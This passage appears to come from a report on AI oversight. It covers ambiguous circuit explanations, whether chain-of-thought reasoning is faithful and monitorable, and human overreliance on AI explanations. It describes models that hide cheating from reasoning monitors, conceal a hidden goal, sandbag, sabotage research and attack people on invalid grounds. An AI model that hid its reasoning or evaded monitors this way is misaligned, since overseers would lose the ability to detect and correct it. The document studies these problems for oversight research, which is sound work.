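Even if a proposed mechanism passes every intervention test, a different account may pass the same tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for alternatives in networks small enough to search thoroughly. One network had two inputs and two hidden layers of three units each, and had to output 1 when exactly one input was 1.

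There are several ways for a network to compute whether exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Or it could check whether the first is 1 and the second 0, then whether the second is 1 and the first 0, and accept either. Both methods produce the same outputs through different intermediate steps.

The researchers ran every circuit in the network, meaning every set of units and connections that links the inputs to the output, with the rest of the network removed. They found 85 that solved the task perfectly. For each of these, they found an average of about 536 ways to interpret its units as logical steps. This gave more than 45,000 accounts in total, most of them incompatible with each other.

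They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two possible procedures and searching the network for places that behaved like the procedures' intermediate steps. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for both procedures. These matches had passed intervention tests, which change the network's activations, so the tests hadn't singled out one explanation.

The circuit search found more accounts in larger networks, with the median rising from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. No network in the main experiment had only one circuit with only one interpretation.

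So many circuits may qualify partly because a circuit passes the test if it can do the task alone. Such a circuit isn't necessarily what produces the answer when the whole network is running. Similarly, if two loan officers would each reach the same decision on an application, that doesn't show which of them made it. A stricter test would also require an explanation of what the parts outside the circuit do. Méloux and colleagues suggest something similar, and doubt that choosing the smallest circuit would be enough.

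They also accept that large language models may differ, since the networks in these experiments were tiny and learned toy tasks. But they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models has to show why. The result from training on several tasks gives some reason to expect fewer accounts in a model that learns many tasks, but nobody can search all the circuits of a large model to check.

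An overseer who wants only to control the model can use either of two accounts that make the same predictions about every input and every change to the network. The choice matters if the accounts make different predictions about a situation that nobody has tested. For example, one account might imply that a model refuses dangerous requests because it recognises the danger, and another that it does so because it recognises certain phrases. An overseer who picked the wrong one would be surprised by the model's response to a rephrased request.

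### Tests that could decide between accounts

The most direct way to check whether readings of internal activity show a network's mechanism would be a blind test, like the one for heatmaps, on networks whose mechanism is known in advance. Some networks would carry out a chosen procedure, some would reach the same outputs by a different procedure, and some would have random weights. Investigators would not be told which kind they were examining, and would have to name each network's procedure or report that they had found none. The test's weakness is that networks built for it may be more orderly inside, and so easier to read, than networks that learn their own procedures.

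For ordinary models, researchers could judge a reading by how well it predicts the model's behavior. Before running any tests, they would write down how the output should change for a list of new inputs and interventions, including some that should have no effect. Someone who had seen only the model's inputs and outputs would make predictions for the same list. If the predictions based on the reading were no more accurate, the reading would have added nothing an overseer could use. When two accounts fit all the existing evidence, the best experiment is one for which they predict different results, such as rephrasing the dangerous request.

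Natural language autoencoders need a test that doesn't rely on the fraction of variance explained. Researchers could train several on the same model, starting each from summaries by a different language model, and see which claims appear in the descriptions from all of them. Claims that appear in only one autoencoder's descriptions are probably left over from its starting summaries. Agreement would be weaker evidence if the summaries shared mistakes, so researchers should also train the model on facts that appear nowhere in the passage, then count how often the descriptions include those facts correctly and how often they contain made-up ones.

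Researchers should run all of these tests on random prompts and count those for which the method gives no answer. A method that explains a quarter of prompts correctly could be quite useful to an overseer if it marks the rest as unexplained. It would be much more dangerous if it gave wrong explanations for the rest with equal confidence.

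## Whether a language model's written reasoning shows how it reached its answer

In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, then asked how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. The researchers traced the calculation with an attribution graph and found a different method. One path estimated the sum at about 92. Another used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum must end in 5. Combining the two results gave 95.

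The model's reply was plausible but unfaithful. Lindsey and colleagues think this happened because the model learned to explain addition separately from learning to add. It learned to explain by imitating explanations that people had written, and it learned to add because training adjusted its weights until its answers were correct, so nothing required the explanation to match the calculation.

An explanation that a language model writes after its answer cannot have affected that answer. A chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer, can affect it, because the model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and each new token depends on all the text so far. If a model adding two numbers first writes "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1", it can use the 15 in the next step. But it may also have settled on the sum before it wrote anything, and then the written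 steps would make no difference.

A language model's written reasoning only sometimes shows how it reached its answer, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, features for the square root of 64 were active, as its written steps implied. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that the researchers could find no trace of. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and wrote steps that would lead to that answer. The cosine case is the weakest evidence of the three, because the attribution graphs used to look for the calculation miss much of what a model computes.

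Researchers can also test whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer by altering that reasoning. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short or inserted a mistake, then checked whether the final answer changed. The answer depended heavily on the written reasoning on some tasks and only slightly on others.

### Asking a model about itself

People often ask a model about itself, such as why it refused a request or whether it recognized a test. Training also shapes these replies, which is one reason to doubt them. Anthropic trained a version of Claude to pursue the hidden goal of exploiting biases in the software that scored its answers. The model tended not to reveal this goal when researchers asked about it directly, but they found internal features that represented it.

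Researchers can check such reports only when they know what happened inside the model. In a 2025 experiment, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added the pattern for a concept to a model's activations and asked whether it noticed an unusual thought. With the most favourable settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, and it almost never reported one when he had added nothing. This suggests that models' reports sometimes draw on their activations, but the model missed the concept too often for its reports to be a reliable way to find out what happened in a particular case.

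### Planted hints

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues tested whether a model's written reasoning mentions what influenced its answer. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 sample questions whose correct answer was always (A), or added a remark that the user favoured a particular answer. Across 13 tasks, these nudges lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The models' written reasoning gave other grounds for the wrong answers. The researchers read 426 of these explanations, and only one mentioned the nudge.

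Those models wrote out their reasoning only because the prompt asked for it. Since late 2024, developers have also built reasoning models, which they train to write long chains of thought by rewarding correct final answers. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found in early tests that reasoning models mentioned planted cues significantly more often than other models.

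Reasoning models can leave out hints that changed their answers. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. One hint was a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was (A). Another was a note that gave the answer and described it as obtained through unauthorised access. In the cases where a model switched to the hinted answer, Claude's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1's did so 39% of the time.

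Some of those switches would have happened without the hint, because models don't always answer the same question in the same way. Suppose a model answers 1,000 four-option questions. After seeing the hints, it switches to the hinted option on 240 questions and to one of the other two options on 80. This suggests that random variation moves about 40 answers to each option, so the hint caused only about 200 of the 240 switches. If the written reasoning mentions the hint in 50 of the 240 cases, the corrected rate is 50/200 = 25%, compared with 50/240 ≈ 21% without the correction. Chen and colleagues made a correction of this kind.

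Claude's reasoning was longer when it left out the hint (about 2,060 tokens on average) than when it mentioned it (about 1,440), so a lack of space doesn't explain the omissions. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on questions with hints that pointed to wrong answers, and rewarded it for giving those answers. The model learned to follow the hints more than 99% of the time, but its reasoning mentioned them less than 2% of the time in five of the six versions of the experiment.

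The rates depend heavily on how researchers run the test. When *Lie to Me* (2026) repeated it, DeepSeek R1 mentioned the hints 74.8% of the time, almost twice the earlier figure. The paper gives three likely reasons: its hints were more explicit, the company serving the model may have updated it, and the language model that judged the texts counted a broader range of statements as mentions. Neither figure is a reliable estimate of how faithful R1's reasoning is in general. But even in the later test, the reasoning for about a quarter of the influenced answers did not mention the hint.

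A hint test measures whether the text mentions one known influence. It does not check the rest of the reasoning, and a mention does not prove that the text is faithful. For example, if the hint is a professor's remark that the answer is (A), a model might write that it will ignore the remark and still choose (A) because of it. The hints were also very easy to use, because a model can follow "the answer is (A)" without working anything out or writing about the hint.

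### Tasks that are too hard to do without writing

It matters that the hints are easy because the best argument for reading a model's reasoning concerns hard tasks. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by about forty researchers from rival AI companies and other organisations, distinguishes two reasons why a model might write down its reasoning: it may tend to do so, or it may be unable to complete the task otherwise. Hint tests don't show which of these reasons applies.

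Language models have to write out long calculations because of the design of transformers, the type of network behind nearly all leading models. For each token, information passes up through a fixed stack of layers. A later layer can send its result back to an earlier one only through the text, which the model reads in again from the bottom of the stack. If a model has 100 layers and each can carry out one step, a calculation that needs 1,000 steps in sequence takes ten passes, so the model has to write down intermediate results at least nine times.

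In 2025, Sydney Von Arx and colleagues at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested this argument by changing the hint experiment to include some hints that were too complicated for the models to follow without writing out their working. In those cases, the reasoning nearly always showed that the model was using the hint. They concluded that written reasoning can be very informative about complex behaviour even if it often leaves out simple influences.

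This is more useful to an overseer than one would expect from the 25% figure. A model may give a wrong answer because it followed a professor's remark that it didn't mention, but it probably has to write down parts of its plan to carry out a long cyberattack. Korbak and colleagues list several ways this argument could fail. The text might contain only the harmless part of the reasoning, or the model might use words with meanings that people can't decode. Some harmful actions also need little planning, such as deleting a company's backups, which might take a single command.

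### An untrue reason can still give a plan away

The position paper is mainly about monitorability. The British government's AI Security Institute defines this in its *Technical primer* (2026) as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Unlike faithfulness, monitorability depends on who is reading the text and what they are looking for.

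Suppose the bank replaces its postcode model with a language model, which writes, "The applicant lives in the South, where many people default, so refuse." The model may have ignored default rates and copied the pattern of past refusals. The explanation would be partly false, but a reviewer looking for the use of postcodes would still catch the problem. A different model might record every step accurately in a shorthand that nobody at the bank can read, so its text would be faithful but useless to the reviewer. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) treats the links from computation to text and from text to monitor as separate, each with its own limits.

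During a cybersecurity test at the institute in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. In its reasoning, the model often stated that the targets were part of the simulation, and gave invalid grounds for this. But it also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. The claim that the targets were simulated is therefore unlikely to fully explain why it attacked.

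A person reading that text could still have seen that an attack was coming. But Järviniemi and colleagues warn that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder. A monitor that accepted such a justification might let the attack go ahead.

Researchers can measure monitorability by checking what a monitor catches, without knowing how the model reached its answer. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used one language model to monitor another for cheating on programming tasks. The monitor caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the reasoning and about 60% when it had only the actions. *Monitoring Monitorability*, first posted in December 2025, also found that monitoring the reasoning worked better than monitoring actions alone. It judged leading models of the time to be generally, though not perfectly, monitorable, and found that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor.

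That last result is compatible with the finding that Claude wrote more when it left out a hint, because a longer text can reveal more about a complicated task and still omit a one-line hint. An overseer should not treat length as a sign that a particular text is complete.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes two measures that are easier to apply. Legibility is whether a person can follow the text, and coverage is whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer. A misleading text can score high on both. In the addition example, the explanation about carrying the 1 is easy to follow and contains enough reasoning to reach 95.

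Written reasoning is also useful after an incident. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) describes the July 2026 break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face as a conspiracy among OpenAI's agents. Investigators of the break-in relied largely on the agents' own written records.

### Why training on the text can make it less honest

Developers of reasoning models usually reward the final answer and don't grade the reasoning, so training gives a model that cheats little incentive to leave the cheating out of its chain of thought. Penalising the model whenever it writes about cheating can teach it to cheat without writing about it.

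Suppose a programming task pays 1 point for passing the tests, and a monitor takes away 1 point if the reasoning mentions cheating. An honest attempt succeeds 60% of the time, while cheating always works:

| What the model does | Average points for the tests | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries honestly | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Cheats and writes about it | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Cheats without writing about it | 1 | 0 | 1 |

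Training strengthens whatever earns the most points, which here is cheating without mentioning it in the reasoning. Baker and colleagues found that when they added a penalty based on the monitor's reading of the reasoning, the model learned to keep cheating without writing down its intentions. The monitor detected less cheating, so the developers would have thought the problem was shrinking.

Training can also change the written reasoning indirectly. According to Korbak and colleagues, training the answers to look good can change the reasoning too, because the same weights may produce both. If developers show the reasoning to the people who rate the answers, the ratings may reward reasoning that looks respectable. Even using a monitor only to find flaws in the training tasks could affect the reasoning over many rounds of training, because the cheating that remains is the kind the monitor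 missed.

Some developers have therefore avoided grading the text. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to its report on Claude Opus 4.5 clarifying that it was still not training on the model's chain of thought. Training on the reasoning might, however, make models reason more safely, so Korbak and colleagues want developers to weigh that possible benefit against the loss of monitorability, and don't want a permanent ban. If a company trains on the text, clean-looking reasoning becomes much weaker evidence that the model is behaving well.

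### The decline in 2026

Both reasons for a model to write down its reasoning weakened during 2026. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that Astra can control its reasoning text better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage.

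Astra also has less need to write out its reasoning. The AI Security Institute tested models on maths problems without letting them write down any working. Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. No earlier model in the test had got beyond problems that would take about 6 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, by a separate group, estimates that the figure is probably 15 to 40 minutes across a wider range of tasks. Using data up to April 2026, the same group had predicted that models would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 by the end of the decade.

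The argument from hard tasks still applies to an attack that takes days to plan, but these results weaken it for the many harmful tasks that would take a skilled person less than 40 minutes. The results are for maths and puzzles, so they don't show how much of a cyberattack Astra could plan without writing out its reasoning.

Astra's design may be part of the reason. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) mentions press reports that it is a "looped transformer", which sends information through the same layers several times before writing a token. OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. In the example with 100 layers, five loops would allow 500 steps before each token, and the 1,000-step calculation would have to pass through the text once instead of nine times.

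Models' control over their written reasoning has also grown. OpenAI measures it by checking whether a model can follow instructions about what its reasoning should contain. The score rose from 16.1% for Sol to 60.9% for Astra, according to the news site Forkast. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* quotes an OpenAI test in which just telling Astra about a monitor could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately. The institute also found that newer models were better at leaving out specified content but struggled to keep doing so over tens of thousands of words.

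This evidence has limits. OpenAI based its findings largely on tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring, and it saw no sign of hidden messages inside ordinary-looking text. The institute's tests of control also used explicit instructions, and it has no figures on how often models leave things out of their written reasoning in normal use. The institute still considers monitoring useful, especially for detecting misconduct that is hard to hide or needs long reasoning.

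OpenAI also reports that Astra behaves better than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra may have misbehaved less often, but if the flags were based partly on its written reasoning, some of the drop could have come from that reasoning revealing less of its misbehaviour. To tell the difference, OpenAI would have to count misbehaviour from the models' actions alone.

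Other companies have reported similar problems. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind describes its Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its earlier models, but says its reasoning is still legible and informative. Anthropic has raised concerns mainly about its most powerful models, the Mythos class. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*, a set of forum notes, describes a test of the first Mythos model, Claude Mythos Preview. Researchers asked it to continue work in which it had already begun to subtly undermine a research project. It kept undermining the project in 7% of cases, compared with 3% for Claude Opus 4.6, and when it did so, its outputs were much more likely to be inconsistent with its reasoning.

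The decline will probably continue. Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied its causes at OpenAI in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* Models that were better at predicting text, and models with certain design changes, could do more without written reasoning. Training by reward and training on text produced by other models could increase a model's control over its written reasoning. Pachocki and colleagues expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor by reading their reasoning. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported on the institute's tests of new models in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. They concluded that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

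Some of the people now arguing over Astra co-wrote the 2025 position paper (TNW, 2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-author, said he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". Experts also disagree about whether models that reason mostly without text will become dominant, according to *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report from the institute. If they do, the 2025 evidence about how much written reasoning reveals will no longer apply to the leading models.

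### Measurements that are still missing

Researchers could test when written reasoning is reliable by repeating METR's experiment with hints that range from trivial to very hard. They would first measure the hardest hint a model can use without writing, then check whether its written reasoning reveals more when hints exceed that limit. They would need to repeat this for every new model, since the limit for maths rose from about 6 minutes to about 40 with Astra. They could also change an intermediate result in the text and see whether the answer changes to match.

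Measuring monitorability, or how reliably reviewers can detect misconduct from a model's written reasoning, requires a fair sample of misconduct. Incidents that investigators found by reading the reasoning can't be used to estimate how often it hides misconduct, because the sample leaves out the hidden cases. Companies could collect cases found in other ways, such as from server logs or user complaints, and have reviewers read the reasoning without knowing which cases involved misconduct. Suppose investigators find 200 forbidden actions in the logs and reviewers recognise 150 of them from the reasoning. The detection rate would be 75% for that sample, which would still omit any misconduct that left no trace in the logs.

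Tests in which researchers tell a model to hide its reasoning show whether it can, but not whether it does so in ordinary use. Researchers should also test models in situations where hiding their reasoning would benefit them but nobody has suggested it. The results would be more convincing if researchers also compared the written reasoning with the model's activations, which might reveal a plan that the text leaves out.

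Outsiders cannot do most of this yet. A company may withhold a model's raw reasoning, partly because competitors could train their own models on it. Davies and Bearman recommend giving qualified outsiders access to the raw text and to relevant details of a model's design. They also want companies to publish how readable and faithful the text is, how much harmful behaviour the monitor misses, and how much more a monitor catches by reading the text than by watching actions alone. At least one leading company has reported each of the five items, but no company has reported all of them.

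Redwood Research proposes tracking how many steps a model can carry out in sequence without writing anything readable. Outside evaluators would verify the figures for all of a company's most capable models, including prototypes it uses only internally. The evaluators might not need to see the models' designs, because they could instead interview employees and give them a way to report false figures.

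## Whether people who see explanations catch more errors

In most experiments on explanations, participants decide a series of cases with a model's advice, and some of them also see explanations. The researchers then compare how often each group decides correctly. Explanations can raise this accuracy even when they lead people to catch fewer of the model's errors.

Suppose a model advises on 100 loan applications and is right about 80 of them. Loan officers accept 70% of its advice, regardless of whether it is right. They decide the other cases themselves and are right 60% of the time, so they get 70 × 0.8 + 30 × 0.6 = 74 cases right. If seeing explanations leads them to accept 85% of the advice, still regardless of whether it is right, they get 85 × 0.8 + 15 × 0.6 = 77 right. Their accuracy has improved, but they now accept 17 of the 20 wrong recommendations, up from 14. Accepting all the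 advice, with no oversight, would get 80 cases right.

| | No explanation | Explanation that persuades | Explanation that helps people check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted, out of 80 | 56 | 68 | 68 |
| Wrong advice accepted, out of 20 | 14 | 17 | 8 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 74 | 77 | 82 |

The officers and the model together beat the model alone only in the last column. Researchers therefore have to report both how often people accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) defines overreliance as the share of a model's wrong predictions that people accept. In the example, overreliance rises from 70% to 85%.

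Some of that agreement is coincidence, because a person working alone might have made the same mistake. Researchers can correct for this by recording each person's answer before showing the advice, then counting how often people who were right switch to a wrong answer. Fok and Weld (2023) point out in *In Search of Verifiability* that accepting wrong advice can also be reasonable if the system is right far more often than the person. The useful comparison is therefore between people who see explanations and similar people who see the same advice without them.

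According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), language models make overreliance harder to measure because they hold conversations and produce long, complex answers. For example, a lawyer who keeps three paragraphs of a model's draft and rewrites the fourth has neither fully accepted nor fully rejected it.

Some experiments cannot measure overreliance because they contain no wrong advice. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, explanations improved accuracy, but participants saw only correct advice.

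### A readable model and a strange apartment

Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested readable models in experiments published in 2021, with 3,800 participants in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple formula that used either two features or eight. Some saw the formula, and others saw only its predictions. The two-feature and eight-feature formulas made practically identical predictions.

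People who saw the two-feature formula were better at working out what the model would predict, but they didn't follow the model's advice more closely than the others. The formula also made people worse at catching large errors. The model priced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms much too high, and people who could see the formula corrected it less than people who saw only the price. The researchers suspected that the extra information had distracted them from the unusual number of bathrooms.

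This is a problem for Rudin's view, because the explanation was the model itself and therefore completely faithful. It is weaker evidence against using readable models in hospitals or banks. The participants were members of the public recruited online, and they read a formula while making one decision after another. The doctors who spotted the asthma term knew medicine and had a different task, which was to examine the whole model before anyone used it.

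Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) tested explanations of an AI that was about as accurate as the participants. People judged whether reviews were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The comparison group saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but explanations did not increase this gain. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong, as in the middle column of the table.

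In their account of this research, Vasconcelos and colleagues note that explanations written by people had a similar effect, so poor explanation software was not the only problem. When the AI was wrong, participants did worse than they would have without it.

### Clinicians and mistaken models

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether heatmaps would protect 457 hospital clinicians from a biased model. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were. Without AI they were right 73.0% of the time. Some of the models were deliberately biased. One, for example, rated patients aged 80 or over as likely to have pneumonia. The table shows the change from 73.0%, in percentage points:

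| | Predictions alone | Predictions with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps for the biased models highlighted areas that had little to do with the disease, so clinicians could in principle have noticed the problem. But showing the heatmaps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost, a difference small enough to be chance. The true effect could plausibly range from a further loss of about 3 points to a recovery of about 7, so the heatmaps may have helped somewhat. They were still a poor safeguard, since clinicians who saw them did much worse than clinicians without AI.

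Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, compared heatmaps with written explanations. Their 85 participants were doctors and medical students who were trained to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays alongside the model's suggested finding: 20 with no explanation, 20 with a heatmap, 20 with a short text, and 20 with both. The researchers set the share of wrong suggestions at 30%, giving about 500 judgements of wrong advice per condition.

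Participants' overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. When the model was wrong, however, their accuracy was 6.2 percentage points lower with text alone than with heatmaps alone, and 7.3 points lower than with both. Participants still preferred the text. They thought the model with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the two were equally accurate.

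Three radiologists had also rated how much correct medical information each explanation contained. An explanation can be largely correct even when the diagnosis is wrong, for example if it accurately describes a shadow on the lung but attributes it to the wrong disease. In such cases, people who read the explanation were 10.1% more likely to accept the wrong diagnosis than people who saw none.

Explanations helped most when they were good for right suggestions and poor for wrong ones. In those cases, text and a heatmap together raised accuracy by 6.3 points compared with showing the suggestion alone. A hospital cannot show explanations only in those cases, because it would have to know already which suggestions were right. It could try to build a model whose explanations are visibly worse when its suggestions are wrong.

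Other medical experiments have found that explanations have little effect of any kind. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found a low risk of bias in only eight (15.7%) of the studies it covered. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant.

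In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive-care doctors chose doses of two drugs. AI advice changed their prescriptions, but adding feature scores did not increase its influence. The doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were had no relation to whether the explanations had affected them. Together with the preference for text in the X-ray experiment, this suggests that a hospital should not rely on its staff's opinions to judge whether an explanation tool works.

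### What the reviews add

Romy Müller's 2024 review of 68 experiments with heatmaps found that they sometimes improved people's performance, but often had no detectable effect and often made it worse. Heatmaps helped more often when participants had to answer a question about the AI, such as what it would predict, than when they had to judge the image itself.

When people were asked about the AI itself, explanations helped mostly in cases where it was wrong. *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022), for example, reports that heatmaps helped participants predict an image network's mistakes but made them slightly worse at predicting its correct answers. This could be useful to a developer who wants to know how a network fails. But someone who correctly predicts that a network will mistake a wolf for a dog already knows the animal is a wolf, so they don't need the heatmap to catch the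 mistake.

When people had to judge the image, which is closer to what a radiologist does, Müller found that explanations helped mostly when the AI was right. This is a problem for oversight, because an overseer needs to catch the cases where the AI is wrong.

Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI, not all of which involved explanations. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. The losses were mainly in decision-making tasks. Whether the AI explained its output made no significant difference.

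That average covers very different tasks and explanations, some of which could help while others harm. The analysis also measured overall performance, which can stay the same even when an explanation makes people accept more wrong advice, as the X-ray experiment shows. The analysis is good evidence against expecting explanations to help in general, but it can't show whether a particular kind works.

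### Explanations that make checking easier

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people rely on wrong advice partly because checking it takes effort. If reading an explanation is as much work as doing the task, many people will skip both and accept the answer. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance only when it makes checking the answer much easier than doing the task themselves.

Five experiments tested a total of 731 people on mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, only one of which could be reached, and a simulated AI suggested one. The AI was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. Some participants also saw the AI's path to its suggested exit highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

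On mazes of 10 × 10 and 25 × 25 squares, the highlighted path made no clear difference to overreliance. On mazes of 50 × 50 squares, which take a long time to solve, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the suggested exit. They were also more accurate overall.

Written directions such as "left, up, right" gave the same path but were tedious to follow, and they helped no more than giving no explanation. In another version the path turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. Overreliance also fell when a correct answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent, so inability to check does not fully explain it.

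The experiment shows that explanations can help people catch errors, but the conditions were unusually favourable because every wrong answer came with a path that visibly broke the rules. By contrast, when a radiology model makes a mistake, its heatmap usually looks much like any other.

Designers can also reduce overreliance by making it harder to accept advice without thinking, for example by delaying the explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment in which such measures reduced acceptance of both wrong and right advice. Participants did best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

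Julian Senoner and colleagues (2024) found that explanations helped people doing real inspection work. In one experiment, workers at an electronics factory made 9,600 judgements about whether products had defects. In the other, radiologists made 5,650 judgements about whether chest X-rays showed lung lesions. About half the participants saw only the AI's score, while the others also saw a heatmap as an explanation. The heatmaps raised performance by 7.7 percentage points among the factory workers and 4.7 points among the radiologists.

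These results are some of the strongest evidence for heatmaps, because the participants were experts doing familiar tasks and the comparison group had the same AI. The main figures measure overall performance, so they don't show how much of the gain came from catching the AI's errors and how much from accepting its correct answers. The factory task also suits heatmaps, because a worker can look at the marked spot on a circuit board and see whether a part is missing.

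### Checking the answer or learning the reasons

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision to the extent that it lets the person verify the model's answer, and that whether it describes how the model reached that answer makes little difference. Their theory would account for both the successes and the failures.

They compare the maze to a class of problems in computer science whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. One such problem is colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. Finding a colouring may take a very long search, but anyone can check a finished one by looking at each link once. Similarly, a highlighted path lets a person check an exit without searching the maze.

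Highlighting the text behind an AI's answer can let people check the answer in one task but not in another. If an AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights that sentence in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can confirm the answer at once. If it calls a film review positive and highlights the praise for the special effects, the reader still has to read the rest, which may say that the film was terrible.

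Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. In 21 of them, people with explanations did not outperform both the AI and people working alone. In three others they did, but so did people who saw the AI's recommendations and confidence scores without explanations. In the remaining five, people with explanations also outperformed both, and these were the only results for which Fok and Weld judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer.

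Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known, when it would be easy to decide that an explanation that helped must have made checking possible. Their theory would be better supported if it predicted new results, and they suggest a test in which people have to find the nearest of three reachable exits from a maze. They predict that showing only the path to the AI's choice won't help, because people can't compare it with the alternatives, but that showing the shortest path to each exit will.

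If the theory is right, explanations can't help much with many of the decisions that worry regulators. A judge who learns that age and previous offences raised a defendant's score still can't verify that the defendant will reoffend, because that depends on future events. A loan officer can't verify that an applicant will repay either, but she can verify some of the facts behind the prediction. If an explanation shows the income the model used, she can check it against the payslip in seconds.

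Fok and Weld also describe two ways that an explanation can fail even when it reveals the model's reasoning. The reasoning may seem believable although the answer is wrong, so the person sees no sign of the error. The person may also reject a correct answer because the reasoning behind it is bad. Their argument concerns single decisions, and they accept that explanations may be more useful for debugging or auditing a model.

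### Experiments with language models

Language models can write a fluent argument for almost any answer, so there is a greater risk that their explanations will persuade people of wrong answers. In 2024 Chenglei Si and colleagues had people check factual claims with either explanations from ChatGPT or passages from a search. People were about equally accurate with both and faster with the explanations, but they relied too much on explanations that were wrong. Asking the model to argue both for and against each claim reduced this overreliance, but people were still not significantly more accurate than with the search passages.

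In an experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025), 308 people answered questions with a language model's help. Explanations made them rely more on both right and wrong answers. They relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself, which fits the theory that people need something they can check. Sun suggests that a model could deliberately point out such conflicts by explaining why its answer is uncertain instead of arguing for it.

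Step-by-step reasoning from an AI improved radiologists' accuracy more than the other forms of advice tested in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). The experiment gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. One group worked without AI. The others received GPT-4's advice as a brief diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the steps were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI and 7.2 points more often than those who saw the brief diagnosis.

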